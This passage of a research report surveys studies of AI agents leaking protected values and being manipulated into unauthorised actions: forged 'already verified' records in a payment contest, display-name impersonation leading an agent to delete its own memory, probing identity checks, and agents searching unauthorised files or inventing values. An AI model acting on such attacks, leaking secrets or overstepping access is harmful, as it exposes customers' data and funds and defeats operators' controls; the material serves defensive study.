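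The overall leak rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate is low partly because the scoring software could read its arguments in only 14 of 24 sessions, and the other ten could not count as leaks. Haiku leaked in five of the 14 readable sessions, or 36%. Each combination of model, pressure and rule also had only one session, so the study can't support a reliable ranking of the models.

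Someone reading only the models' replies would have missed many of these leaks. The two DeepSeek models accounted for 26 of the 60 leaking sessions, and the text around the tool call did not mention making an exception to the rule in any of their sessions. Dong and colleagues captured every proposed call on their own machine and executed none of them, so their figures show what the models put into arguments, not what an outside service received.

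In that experiment, the prompt contained the protected values from the start. A web form can also lead an agent to collect values that the user never supplied. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built local websites for a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. The user's summary document left out one value that the form required. The agent could find it in other files or account pages, which the user had not authorised for the task. The websites also had optional fields, with text suggesting that extra information would be helpful.

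An agent missing a value could leave the field blank or ask the user, but it often searched the other sources instead. Everything it read entered its context, and some of it then went into the optional fields. In the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an over-disclosure score of 0% when the summary was complete and 58.1% when one value was missing. The score combines how many categories of surplus information the agent submitted with how sensitive they were.

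The missing field did not always have this effect. In the job application, three models made up an email address instead of searching for the real one, and the submission failed validation. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. They followed the website's suggestions and added other people's contact details and payment information, whereas they had filled in only the required fields when a value was missing.

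Cheong and colleagues report average unauthorised disclosure of about 37% across three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to a browser). This figure is the average of two scores, 36.2% for surplus information about the user and 38.6% for information about other people, not the share of runs that leaked. Both scores cover only runs that completed the task.

Explicit restrictions reduced what the agents submitted more than what they read. In the medical task, a list of permitted sources and fields brought disclosure to zero, but the agents still opened sensitive sources. If a refund agent did the same, the code would be in its context, where a later tool call could use it. In a smaller test, a separate model checked each form before submission and cleared optional fields that the summary did not support. This reduced the over-disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2%. The checker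 did not change required fields, so it missed some cases in which GPT-5.4 had put sensitive details in one.

### Shared memory and messages between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents. A shop might have one agent that talks to customers, another that checks orders and a third that issues refunds. The agents share information through messages or a shared memory. The customer sees only the final reply, so a code can reach every agent without appearing on the customer's screen.

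*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks in these internal channels with 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Five models of the GPT-4o generation produced 4,979 valid runs. Each task came with private data and a list of the fields it required. Any other private field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak.

Dividing the work among several agents reduced the share of final answers that leaked private data from 43.2% to 27.2%. But private data also leaked into shared memory in 46.7% of runs and into messages between agents in 68.8%. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then gave the user an appointment confirmation that leaked no private data.

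El Yagoubi and colleagues say that checking only the final output misses 41.7% of violations. That number is the difference between the 68.9% of runs that leaked in at least one of the three channels and the 27.2% that leaked in the final answer, so it is a share of all runs. Of the runs that leaked, a check of final answers would miss about 61%.

These rates depend on a strict definition of a leak, which includes sending unnecessary data to another agent even if the same company runs both agents and no outsider sees the data. The definition is reasonable for a refund code, because each additional agent that receives the code can repeat it to someone or put it into a tool call.

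Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, used 485 of the same tasks to find out where a protected value goes when a system has more agents. They started with two agents, then expanded to four, seven and ten, running the open model Qwen3-32B. The share of tasks with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the value reached at least one of the added agents in roughly 34% to 52% of tasks, depending on the arrangement. When the agents were in direct contact with one another, ten spread the value no more than four did.

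The leak rate depended heavily on the software connecting the agents. In a comparison of eight frameworks with the same model and tasks, it was 43.4% in AutoGen and 0.3% in Google ADK. The model also mattered: in the larger systems, the secret reached an added agent in 9% to 12% of tasks with Gemini-3.7-Flash and in 57% to 66% with GPT-5-mini. A diagram of which agents can talk to each other is therefore not enough to predict how far a code will spread.

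Shared memory may explain part of the difference between frameworks. In AutoGen, each agent has to repeat a value in a message before the next one can read it. In a hierarchy of seven agents, the value reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when an added agent was in direct contact with the agent that first disclosed it, but in only 2.8% when every path went through an intermediary. LangGraph keeps earlier information in a state that later agents can read. LangGraph's figures were 55.9% and 60.3%, so an intermediary gave no protection.

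Ogundoyin and Ikram also recorded when a value first appeared. Across all channels, they counted 339 first disclosures in 970 runs of up to 20 turns. Of these, 19 came in turn 1, 211 (62.2%) in turns 2 and 3, and only 66 in the last ten turns. Limiting the length of conversations would therefore have prevented few of them.

Questions that asked for confirmation led to disclosure in 25.9% of turns, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. An agent asked to confirm something can evidently reveal the value itself as well as answer yes or no. The researchers scripted the type of each turn after the first, so the early peak in disclosure may partly reflect where the scripts placed these questions.

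The PRISM study follows secrets through a chain of agents that all add to one shared context. If each later agent has some chance of repeating a secret, the chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If three later agents each have a 10% chance of repeating the secret, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The formula treats the agents' chances as independent once their contexts are fixed. In practice, an agent that repeats the secret adds another copy to the context, which can make the next agent more likely to repeat it.

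Tapwal and colleagues tested a chain of four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that planned the work, gathered information, wrote code and carried out the task. Without a defence, the final output contained at least one secret in 71.2% of 2,000 tasks. The rate was 70.4% when the request applied little pressure to reveal secrets and 73.5% when it applied a lot, which suggests that passing the context along mattered more than the pressure. But every task belonged to one of 13 attack categories, so the study doesn't show how often the same chain would leak secrets during normal work.

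A protective instruction lowered the leak rate to 49.3%. The researchers' monitor reduced it to zero by tracking how the model chose each token and stopping the model before it completed a secret. When the monitor had no access to the model's token probabilities, 1.4% of tasks still leaked a secret.

### Whether a disclosed value can authorise anything

A refund code with one wrong digit is useless, whereas a paraphrased diagnosis still reveals the illness, so leak rates for personal data can't be applied directly to codes. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked whether leaked names, account numbers and similar values were correct, and found that 48.5% of those they could check were accurate overall. AutoGen leaked most often and also reproduced values most accurately, at 87.2%, while LlamaIndex leaked rarely and got 36.2% right.

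How often agents disclose a value also depends on its form. In the hierarchy of seven agents, Gemini-3.7-Flash passed account numbers, dates of birth and other structured identifiers to added agents in at most 3.7% of cases, but internal notes in 36.4%. Agents may therefore pass on a code more often when it is inside a supervisor's note than when it is on its own, although the experiment did not test this.

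Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for protected values that someone could infer from messages that did not state them. They checked 179,098 instances and pairs of messages and confirmed no such case. This result supports searching for direct copies of a code. It is weaker evidence about refund limits, because the recipients in the experiment only read what arrived and could not send a series of requests and learn from each refusal.

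Of the studies described here, only GapLeak followed a value from where the agent read it to a completed action. The agent found the information and submitted the form, and that submission was the disclosure. Dong and colleagues stopped at the proposed tool call, and the other leakage studies stopped when the value appeared in an output or an internal channel. None of them gave a disclosed value back to an agent to see whether it would unlock a payment, whereas Tensor Trust players did try the access codes they obtained. The agent or its software still has to accept a leaked value, so a 60% leak rate doesn't mean a 60% chance of an unauthorised refund.

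## How agents come to accept a recited fact as permission

Companies have long identified callers by asking for facts the account holder should know, such as a billing address. Apple's support line did this when it reset Mat Honan's password for a stranger. Language models now answer such calls. Some agents also have to judge which person in a room is speaking, or whether a message comes from their owner, often from evidence no more reliable than a billing address.

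### Identity checks by knowledge

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests a voice agent called Riley, which freezes, cancels, replaces and activates credit cards for a fictional bank. The caller gives the last four digits of a card so that Riley can find the account, then a name and either the address or the phone number on file. Riley may look up the record to check these answers, but must not read anything back, not even the card's status, until they match. If they don't match, Riley must refuse and refer the caller to a published phone number.

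Honan's attackers would have passed this check because they had his name, his billing address and the last four digits of his card. An agent that follows the procedure perfectly still establishes only that the caller knows these three facts. The benchmark tests whether agents follow the procedure when a caller pushes back.

Meyer and colleagues ran each of 100 scenarios three times on 11 voice systems, for 33 calls per scenario. A simulated caller with a private goal spoke to the agent, and a separate language model graded the conversation, the tool calls and their results.

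| What the caller tried | Calls handled correctly, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Branch-manager bypass | 33 |
| Bank-employee pressure | 32 |
| Spoken prompt injection | 32 |
| Claim of having already passed the check | 29 |
| Probing for which detail was wrong | 13 |
| Repeated failed verification | 11 |
| Probing for the name or address on file | 11 |

The agents handled 95% of the calls in the first four rows correctly, but only 35% of those in the last three. Often an agent refused to act on the account but told the caller which detail was wrong. The caller could then correct that detail and call again, so the refusal only delayed them.

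The design makes this mistake easy because Riley needs the customer's record in its context to check the answers. The model therefore has the correct name and address while it talks to someone who has just got them wrong, and only an instruction stops it from repeating them.

An overall score would hide the problem, because the agents handled 73.4% of calls correctly across all the adversarial scenarios, compared with 65.8% for simple, cooperative callers. Six of the 11 systems ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so 18 of the 33 calls in each row depend on that model's behaviour. The researchers did not compare the grading model with human judgements, and they counted ungraded calls as failures. But only 57 of the 3,300 calls were ungraded, and the gap between 95% and 35% is probably too wide for grading errors to explain.

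In the four failures in the row about earlier verification, the recited fact is a claim that a check has already taken place, and the caller supplies nothing that the check requires. Attackers can also forge a record of a completed check, as some did against the payment agent in *APort Vault*.

### Moving the comparison into a tool

The same team later built Rory, an agent that answers the billing line of a fictional electricity company and never sees the record it checks callers against (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026, *VAmoS Part Deux*). A caller gives an account number, a full name and one further fact: the last four digits of a card, a postal code or the amount of the last bill. Rory passes these to a verification tool, which compares them with the company's records and returns only whether they match and, after a failure, how many attempts remain. Three failures lock further verification.

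No account tool runs until the details match. The tools then act only on the verified account, even if the model names another, much like the repaired record lookup in Quarkslab's medical assistant.

The design also prevents the leak Riley was prone to. Rory can't reveal the postal code on file to an unverified caller because the model hasn't received it, and it can't report which detail was wrong because the tool doesn't return that information.

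Meyer and colleagues tested 14 voice systems in 4,200 calls and excluded 402 calls affected by faults in the benchmark. In 99.0% of the calls with a verdict, the agent neither used an account tool nor disclosed account data before verification. This figure is weak evidence of how the agents would handle impostors, because the tasks gave callers a genuine customer's details and had them ask for help with bills and payments, and none required the agent to turn someone away. A call could also count as a success if the caller never verified. The result cannot be compared with Riley's scores because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks and in the systems they tested.

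Four weaknesses remain in Rory's check.

The model can still invent a reason for a failure. Rory's prompt tells it not to guess which detail was wrong, but no software enforces that. An invented reason reveals nothing about the record, since the model has no more information than the caller. But it can harm an honest customer, who may then "correct" a detail that was right.

The name test is also loose. Speech recognition often misspells names, so the tool compares them using Soundex, which requires the same first letter but allows some differences in the spelling of the rest. In 1,027 of the 4,200 calls, the caller passed verification only because of this allowance. An exact comparison would have rejected those answers from genuine customers, but the allowance also gives an impostor more answers that work. Soundex still rejects "Kamila" for "Camila" because the first letters differ.

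A more basic problem is that the caller chooses the third fact, so the check is only as strong as the easiest of the three. Someone who has the right account number and name but guesses the card digits has three chances in 10,000. But a paper electricity bill usually shows the account number, name, postal code and amount due, so anyone who takes one from a recycling bin can pass on the first attempt without triggering the lock.

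An agent that knows whose account it is can still handle it wrongly. The agents made exactly the required account changes in only 54.8% of calls. Some missed an action the customer had confirmed, and others stated the wrong policy limit.

In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of keeping records away from the model. They built voice agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics company, and had an automated attacker based on GPT-4o try to manipulate them. They tested one arrangement in which the agents could read the stored records directly and another in which they could only send queries through an intermediate layer.

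With direct access, the attacker got past the identity check in 9.2% to 18.0% of attempts, depending on which of seven models ran the agent, and obtained private data in 13.6% to 27.8%. With query-only access, both rates fell to zero for every model. The exact percentages are doubtful. Li and colleagues describe 50 attempts per model for each type of attack, which can't produce a rate such as 10.4%. Zero successes in 50 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current. Still, both rates fell for all seven models, which fits the reasoning behind Rory's design.

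The bank agent in *Aegis* has a weakness that Rory lacks. When a customer passes the identity check, the authentication function returns a session token to the model, which must copy it into each later tool call, so the result of the check is itself a bearer secret in the model's context.

### Requesters named by the model

A shared assistant in a car or a meeting room serves several people with different permissions. Each request has to be matched to a person before the assistant can apply that person's permissions. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which the model was responsible for this matching.

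At the start of each session, simulated participants stated their name, ID, role and permissions. Every tool call then had to include the ID of the person whose request it carried out. The tool looked up that ID in a list of permissions and refused the call if the person lacked the required permission. The tool could not check the voice and relied on the ID the model supplied, so it could apply the permission rule correctly and still act for the wrong person.

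In one session at a restaurant, Avery had permission to read the reservation, Blake had permission to divide the bill by item, and Cameron, the server, had no permission to use the tools. When Cameron asked how many guests were in the booking, Gemini 3.8 Live mistook Cameron for Avery and read the reservation twice under Avery's ID. It also tried to read the reservation under Blake's ID, was refused, and then refused to divide the bill for Blake, even though Blake had permission.

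Lin and colleagues ran four systems through 408 cases with tools. Depending on the system, between 21.81% and 71.81% of sessions contained at least one call whose declared requester or scope conflicted with what the speaker had asked for or was allowed to do. Many of these sessions looked successful from the outcome alone.

| System | Sessions completed successfully | Completed without any such call | Share of successes that included one |
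|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 65.4% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 65.0% | 46.8% | 28% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 57.6% | 46.6% | 19% |
| Seeduplex 3.0 | 50.0% | 26.0% | 48% |

The range from 21.81% to 71.81% includes calls that the tools rejected, and it counts honest confusion over who was speaking the same as an attempt to exceed someone's authority, so it is not the rate at which people obtained things they had no right to. Even when a call is otherwise harmless, the wrong ID does lasting damage because the tool's log will show that Avery asked for something Cameron wanted.

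The agents also respected permissions better when they were only talking than when they were using tools. Lin and colleagues scored each system on how well it respected privacy and authority and, where relevant, treated participants fairly. All four systems scored between 96% and 98% in scenarios without tools and between 55% and 84% in scenarios with them. The two sets contained different tasks, which may explain some of the drop. Tool use may also be harder because a tool call has to name one person as the approver, which a conversational answer can leave vague.

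### Display names and circular confirmations

The speakers in those sessions were mostly trying to do ordinary tasks, whereas *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate impersonation of an agent's owner. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and access to a command line. One agent, Ash, took instructions from its owner, Chris, through the chat service Discord.

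A researcher took the display name "Chris" and made privileged requests in a channel where Ash had already turned them down. Ash noticed that the user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was not the owner's, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as Chris based on the name and the tone of the messages.

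Ash followed the researcher's instructions and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past interactions. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access to it.

This was one agent running on one model, Kimi K2.5, so it can't show how common the failure is. The two channels are still worth comparing because Discord gave the researcher the same ID in both, and Ash checked it against the owner's ID only the first time. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions so that it is available in every channel. That would help, but the model could still skip the check, whereas a few lines of ordinary code could run it on every message.

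Asking for confirmation is a safeguard only if the answer comes through a channel that the requester doesn't control. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes two other cases from the same study. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the same unauthorised person in the same conversation. In the other, two agents correctly distrusted an email, but then tried to verify the owner by asking a Discord account to vouch for itself, though the account might have been compromised. Amazon's support line made the same mistake when it accepted confirmation from Honan's attackers.

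A software check can also treat a changeable name as proof of identity. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines the open-source framework on which Ash ran. OpenClaw keeps lists of people whose messages an agent may act on. Its connection to Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, accepted a sender if either the permanent user ID or the display name matched the list. Users can change their display names, so anyone could pass the check by taking a permitted person's name. The connection to Telegram had the same fault with usernames. The developers later stopped the Nextcloud connection from matching on display names.

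In these cases, code outside the model made the decision, as it should, and checked every message. The check still failed because it relied on a value that the requester could choose. A shop gains little by moving its refund rule from the prompt into software if that software reads the customer's role from a field the customer fills in.

A recipient can acquire false authority in the same way. Personal agents often keep a profile of their owner that lists preferred contacts and storage locations. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) found that when an attacker added a destination to this profile, the agent later treated it as one the owner had already approved. The agent recognised that the material was sensitive but sent it anyway, because it associated the profile with the owner's wishes. A log can show that a claim about a past event is false, but no comparable record can show that a stated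 preference is false, so the safest check is on who wrote the entry.

### One caller's authorisation serving another

Sometimes the later requester doesn't have to claim anything. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that holds the credentials for a service, such as a company's Slack workspace, and carries out the tool calls agents send it. The service receives only the server's credentials, so any check on whose calls to accept has to happen in the server.

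*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways servers make that decision. Some check nothing. Others obtain authorisation once, store it and apply it to every later call from any caller. A smaller number tie the authorisation to the caller and ask again when a new caller appears. Huang and colleagues call the failure to distinguish callers "caller identity confusion".

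Suppose the refund shop connects two agents to one MCP server. A supervisor logs in through the staff agent in the morning, and the server stores the authorisation. In the afternoon, the agent that talks to customers sends the server a refund request. The server finds the stored authorisation and pays, although the customer never recited a code or claimed a role. The server is a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler.

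Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to how developers write servers, not to a flaw in the MCP specification. In an ordinary web application, the program a user logs into can pass on the user's identity with each request. In an MCP system, a language model, often run by another company, sits between the user and the server, and the server can't depend on the model to pass on that identity reliably. Storing one successful login is a convenient solution that also lets an agent work without interrupting its user.

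The researchers analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers to find out how common this is. For each tool, their software traced the path from an incoming call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and searched for a permission check along it. Where the code alone was inconclusive, they ran the tool and observed whether the call went through. They classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure.

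That percentage includes servers that never require authorisation, as well as those that let one caller use another's. The detailed breakdown adds up to a different total, 3,160 insecure entries. Of these, 1,279 (about 40%) have no authorisation check, 242 check once and save the result, and 1,639 perform some check at runtime but rely on stored state or apply the check inconsistently.

An outsider also has to be able to reach the server. A server that accepts calls only from one program on the same computer is in much less danger than one open to a network, even if their code is identical. In a smaller check that gives a better idea of the immediate danger, the same team found that eight of 87 popular MCP-related projects had authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

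Only 35% of the entries for servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars counted as secure, compared with 48% of those for servers with 50 stars or fewer. The more popular group has only 73 entries, so the difference may not mean much.

### Knowing the rules without a code

Many requests need no code or identity check beyond an ordinary login. The agent decides them by applying a policy, and a customer who knows the policy can prepare for it.

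How much a customer gains from knowing a rule depends on where the agent gets its facts. Suppose the refund shop lets customers keep broken goods that cost less than $50. A customer who knows this rule knows to say that a $45 lamp arrived broken, and the agent has nothing to check the claim against. Now suppose the shop allows customers to cancel an order only within 24 hours of purchase or before shipment. The shop's own database holds the time of purchase and the shipping status. If software reads both from there, knowing the rule gives the customer no advantage.

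In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), IBM researchers describe CRAFT, an automated attacker built around this kind of knowledge. Its cooperating agents pick out the parts of a company's policy relevant to a goal, plan an approach and then talk to the customer-service agent. The researchers conclude that testing policy-adherent agents effectively takes a combination of policy knowledge, strategic reasoning and planning before the conversation starts. This supports the view that an attacker benefits from knowing the rules, but it does not show how much that knowledge helps on its own. Newer models may also respond differently.

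None of the more recent experiments compares callers who have read the policy with callers who haven't, so their evidence on the question is indirect. Li and colleagues gave their attacker five personas, including a technical expert who used specialist knowledge to seem credible and a caller who claimed to work for the company. The choice of persona changed success rates by only a few percentage points. Sounding knowledgeable evidently added little, but a caller can sound knowledgeable without knowing exactly which exception to invoke.

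A caller can also get an agent to break a rule by objecting to it. Riley must offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. Meyer and colleagues found that the agents followed this procedure in one call out of 33 when callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, and in 13 when callers were merely impatient and tried to skip the offer. The same systems almost never let callers bypass the identity check. They seem to have treated the identity check as a security measure and the freeze as a courtesy that a customer could decline, even though both were in the same prompt.

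Keeping records away from the model does not solve this problem. In *Aegis*, the arrangement that reduced successful identity attacks to zero still let attackers gain unauthorised privileges in 3.2% to 14.8% of attempts. These attacks depended on persuading the agent to approve something, such as a higher credit limit, which it can do without reading any record. Li and colleagues also tried planting false instructions in the conversation or its records. This succeeded in 7.2% to 15.2% of attempts under query-only access, a higher rate than under direct access for five of the seven models.

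Low rates offer limited comfort when an attacker can try again. At 3.2%, the best result for any model in the privilege tests, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

1 − 0.968²⁰ ≈ 0.48

Agents vary from one call to the next, though real attempts are not fully independent. In the electricity company's tests, the median system passed 45 of the 100 tasks on some of its three attempts and failed them on others, partly because the background noise changed.

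The lockout for wrong codes does not limit such attempts. If the shop counted every refused request instead, it would lock out some customers for arguing about refunds they are owed.

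## A payment agent tested with 4,371 human attacks

In March 2026, APort Technologies held a public contest in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's AI tellers into transferring money. The company develops a policy engine, which is software that runs outside the model and allows or denies each tool call by fixed rules. Its founder, Uchi Uchibeke, later replayed the attacks on 14 models, with and without the engine, and published the results that September in *APort Vault*.

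Unlike most of the leakage studies, this experiment recorded whether simulated money moved. One of its levels required a code, an approved recipient and an amount within a limit, the same three conditions as the refund shop's rule.

### From a live contest to 225,964 replays

Each of the contest's five levels had its own agent, which ran on a Claude model and could check balances, look up recipients and transfer funds. Contestants chatted with the agent and won the level if a payment went through. Levels 3, 4 and 5 carried prizes of $500, $1,000 and $5,000.

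Uchibeke started with 4,750 recorded attempts and removed 372 empty ones and seven that contained personal information. He replayed the remaining 4,371 on models ranging from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, each at the level where the contestant had used it. The model received only the contestant's last message in single-turn replay, and all of the contestant's messages in order in multi-turn replay. An evaluation is one replay of one attack on one model, with or without the engine. Uchibeke completed 225,964 of the 244,776 evaluations he had planned.

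The contestants wrote their messages in response to one agent's replies, and the replays sent the same messages even when another model answered differently. Uchibeke's *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker* gives the share of live attempts that won at each level. The table shows those shares next to the share of replays, run without the engine, in which the model requested a transfer.

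| Level | What the policy permitted | Live attempts that won | Replays with a transfer request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000 to anyone | 74.6% | 10.9% |
| 2 | Up to $2,500 to three approved recipients | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| 3 | Up to $500 to one approved recipient, with a daily cap | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | Up to $1,000 to one approved recipient, with caps, an audit code and a safeguard against duplicate payments | 87.2% | 79.4% |
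| 5 | No payments at all | 0.0% | 25.3% |

The attacks lost most of their effectiveness in replay at Levels 1 to 3, probably because the models were different and the messages were fixed. At Level 4 they worked almost as well as they had originally. The Level 5 figure instead results from the prompt, which instructed the model to call the transfer tool and described a guard that would intercept the call.

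Uchibeke counted payments by reading the executed tool calls. He also had two language models read the transcripts and judge the outcomes. Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of the transfers that the tool calls confirmed, but Mistral Medium 3.5 found 64.4%. A bank that relied on a model to review its agent's conversations could miss many payments.

### Level 4, where the context supplied all three requirements

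The Level 4 system prompt instructed the agent to process a transfer if it had a valid audit code, went to an approved recipient and was within the limit. The transaction history showed earlier payments, with valid codes, to the only approved recipient, and the lookup tool confirmed that recipient. An attacker could get the agent to reveal everything the rule depended on, or leave the model to fill it in.

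Without the engine, the models requested a transfer in 27,757 of 34,972 Level 4 evaluations, or 79.4%. Only 25 evaluations ended with a payment to a forbidden recipient.

The choice of model made little difference. When every model received the same 1,293 attacks in single-turn replay, the request rate ranged from 71.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 84.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 80.2%. For 809 of those attacks, all 14 models requested a transfer and paid the approved recipient.

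The prompt told the models to process documented transfers to that recipient, so counting each of these requests as a successful attack would be a mistake. Uchibeke warns that calling the payments legitimate would be equally wrong. He did not judge the requesters' intentions or whether their stated reasons were true. All the messages came from people trying to win a contest, so presumably none of them was owed anything, but the three conditions don't test that.

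The audit code was also much weaker than the shop's refund code. In the live contest, the engine checked only that a code had the right format. If the refund shop did the same, it would accept any six-digit number, and someone who knew only that codes have six digits would succeed on the first attempt. According to Uchibeke, the winner used the lookup tool many times to find the approved recipient and then got the model to reveal the format. Uchibeke adapted the replay engine from the contest's server, so it presumably also checked only the format.

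The organisers responded to the winner's method by limiting each attempt to ten lookups. The limit slows down someone who is testing names, but it doesn't help if the history already shows the right one.

The engine refused a transfer for lack of a code in only 37 of its 1,397 decisions at Level 4 in the live contest, and in nine of 24,951 transfer calls in the replay. In nearly all the other calls, either the attacker had supplied an acceptable code or the model had added one. *APort Vault* doesn't separate these two cases, which need different defences. Uchibeke released the attack texts and tool calls for nearly all the models, so another researcher could count how often the code came from the attacker.

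### What the policy engine stopped

When switched on, the engine compared each requested transfer with the level's policy before the transfer ran. The models, prompts, settings and tools stayed the same. Levels 2 to 4 give the fairest comparison because their policies permitted some recipients and forbade others.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the engine | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 76,842 | 69,297 |
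| Model requested a transfer | 28,543 (37.1%) | 25,527 (36.8%) |
| A payment went through | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| A forbidden recipient received money | 140 | 0 |

The two columns don't contain exactly the same runs, because Uchibeke completed fewer with the engine. He therefore also compared 68,970 pairs of runs with the same model, attack and type of replay. In those pairs, forbidden recipients received money 105 times without the engine and never with it.

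Zero failures in a sample doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Evaluations based on the same contestant's messages also tend to succeed or fail together, so Uchibeke calculated an upper bound from the 790 separate sessions behind them. If a session had probability p of producing a forbidden payment, the chance of seeing none in 790 sessions would be (1 − p)⁷⁹⁰. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3/790 = 0.38%

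so the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.38% per session. Counting all 69,297 evaluations as independent would have given a bound of 0.0043%, which is far too optimistic.

Even 0.38% may be somewhat low, because one person could start several sessions. Uchibeke reports in *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions* that the live contest's 1,151 sessions came from 459 internet addresses. If each address represented one person, the same calculation would give a bound of at least 3/459, or about 0.65%.

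Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient at Levels 2 to 4, even without the engine. Uchibeke argues that a bank shouldn't rely on one of them instead, because they requested payments about as often as the others, and a record of zero on this set of attacks doesn't show they would resist new ones. The statistics alone can't show that the engine is safer, since each of the five models would get about the same 0.38% bound. The better argument for the engine is that it uses ordinary code to compare the recipient with a list, so an attacker can't change the result by rewording a message.

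### Why 25,370 payments still went through

Of the 25,370 evaluations in which a payment went through with the engine on, 24,814 were at Level 4. The engine approved these payments because they met the policy. It checked the recipient, the amount and the code, but not whether the requester was entitled to use the code.

Across Levels 2 to 4, the engine evaluated 25,640 transfer calls and denied 187: 148 for a forbidden recipient, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for exceeding a limit and nine for a missing audit code. At Level 4 it allowed 99.7% of the calls. Uchibeke says the defence had not failed when it allowed the live contest's Level 4 payments, because "the policy was satisfiable".

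That describes the software fairly, but it would do little to reassure a bank. The recipient list kept money out of the attackers' own accounts, but it could not stop payments that nobody was owed, and the refund shop's list had the same limitation.

Every message in the replay came from an attacker, so the figures don't measure how often the engine would block honest customers. The engine doesn't refuse everything. At Level 1, where the policy permitted any recipient, it allowed 1,912 of 1,928 transfer calls. But a strict policy could still block legitimate payments that its author didn't foresee.

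Uchibeke has a financial interest in the result, and he designed, ran and analysed the experiment himself. He reduced the risk of bias by registering the plan in advance, taking the main outcome from tool calls instead of anyone's judgement, and releasing the data and analysis code. He also registered a plan to have people label about 300 evaluations to check the two judging models, but did not complete it. The main totals don't depend on those models.

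The replay used a local copy of the company's hosted engine. The two engines agreed on all 100 test cases that Uchibeke compared, but at Level 4 the local copy required an audit code that the company's published policy doesn't enforce. The Level 4 result is therefore not direct evidence about that policy. The difference probably matters little for forbidden recipients, because the recipient list blocks transfers to them with or without a code.

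### False claims that a check had been passed

Only 24 of the 790 sessions produced any of the 140 forbidden payments. One session produced 67 of them, and ten sessions, including that one, produced 90%.

Most of the forbidden payments also came from a single method. In 103 attempts from eight sessions, all at Level 2, contestants included a forged record of the agent having already checked and approved the recipient. In multi-turn replay without the engine, these attempts led to 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 evaluations. All the other Level 2 attacks produced two in multi-turn replay.

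The forged records worked only once in 532 single-turn evaluations. They apparently depended on earlier messages in the conversation, so a test that sent each attack as a single message would have missed nearly all of these failures.

If the model accepts a false record of this kind, the payment can appear to follow the policy, so the attacker doesn't have to ask the model to break its rules. Riley, the credit card agent, sometimes failed in the same way when callers claimed they had already passed its identity check.

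Ordinary claims of authority, the most common type of attack, were much less successful. They led to 18 forbidden payments in 36,551 evaluations at Levels 2 to 4 without the engine. Uchibeke sorted the attacks into types by matching words and patterns, so these groups are approximate. The models may also have accepted more of these claims than the count shows, because a payment to an approved recipient doesn't count as forbidden.

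The forged records affected seven models: both DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max. The three Claude models, the two Gemini models, GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 made no forbidden payments in response to them. But across the whole experiment, OpenAI's input filter rejected 538 of GPT-6 Astra's evaluations before the message reached the model. Uchibeke counted these as evaluations with no transfer, so Astra's results partly reflect the filter.

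With the engine on, the forged records produced no forbidden payments in 1,234 multi-turn evaluations. The engine ignored claims made in the conversation and looked up the actual recipient. Two of the seven affected models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had no multi-turn runs with the engine. It would probably have blocked their forbidden payments too, since it applies the same comparison whichever model sends the request.

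No attack at Levels 2 to 4 led to a forbidden payment on more than five models. A bank that switched models after an attack would probably stop that attack, but Uchibeke points out that it would gain no general protection.

### Why 74.6% and 0% are not like for like

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) had already reported results from the live contest. Under the permissive policy at Level 1, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, while none of the 879 attempts under the restrictive policy at Level 5 did.

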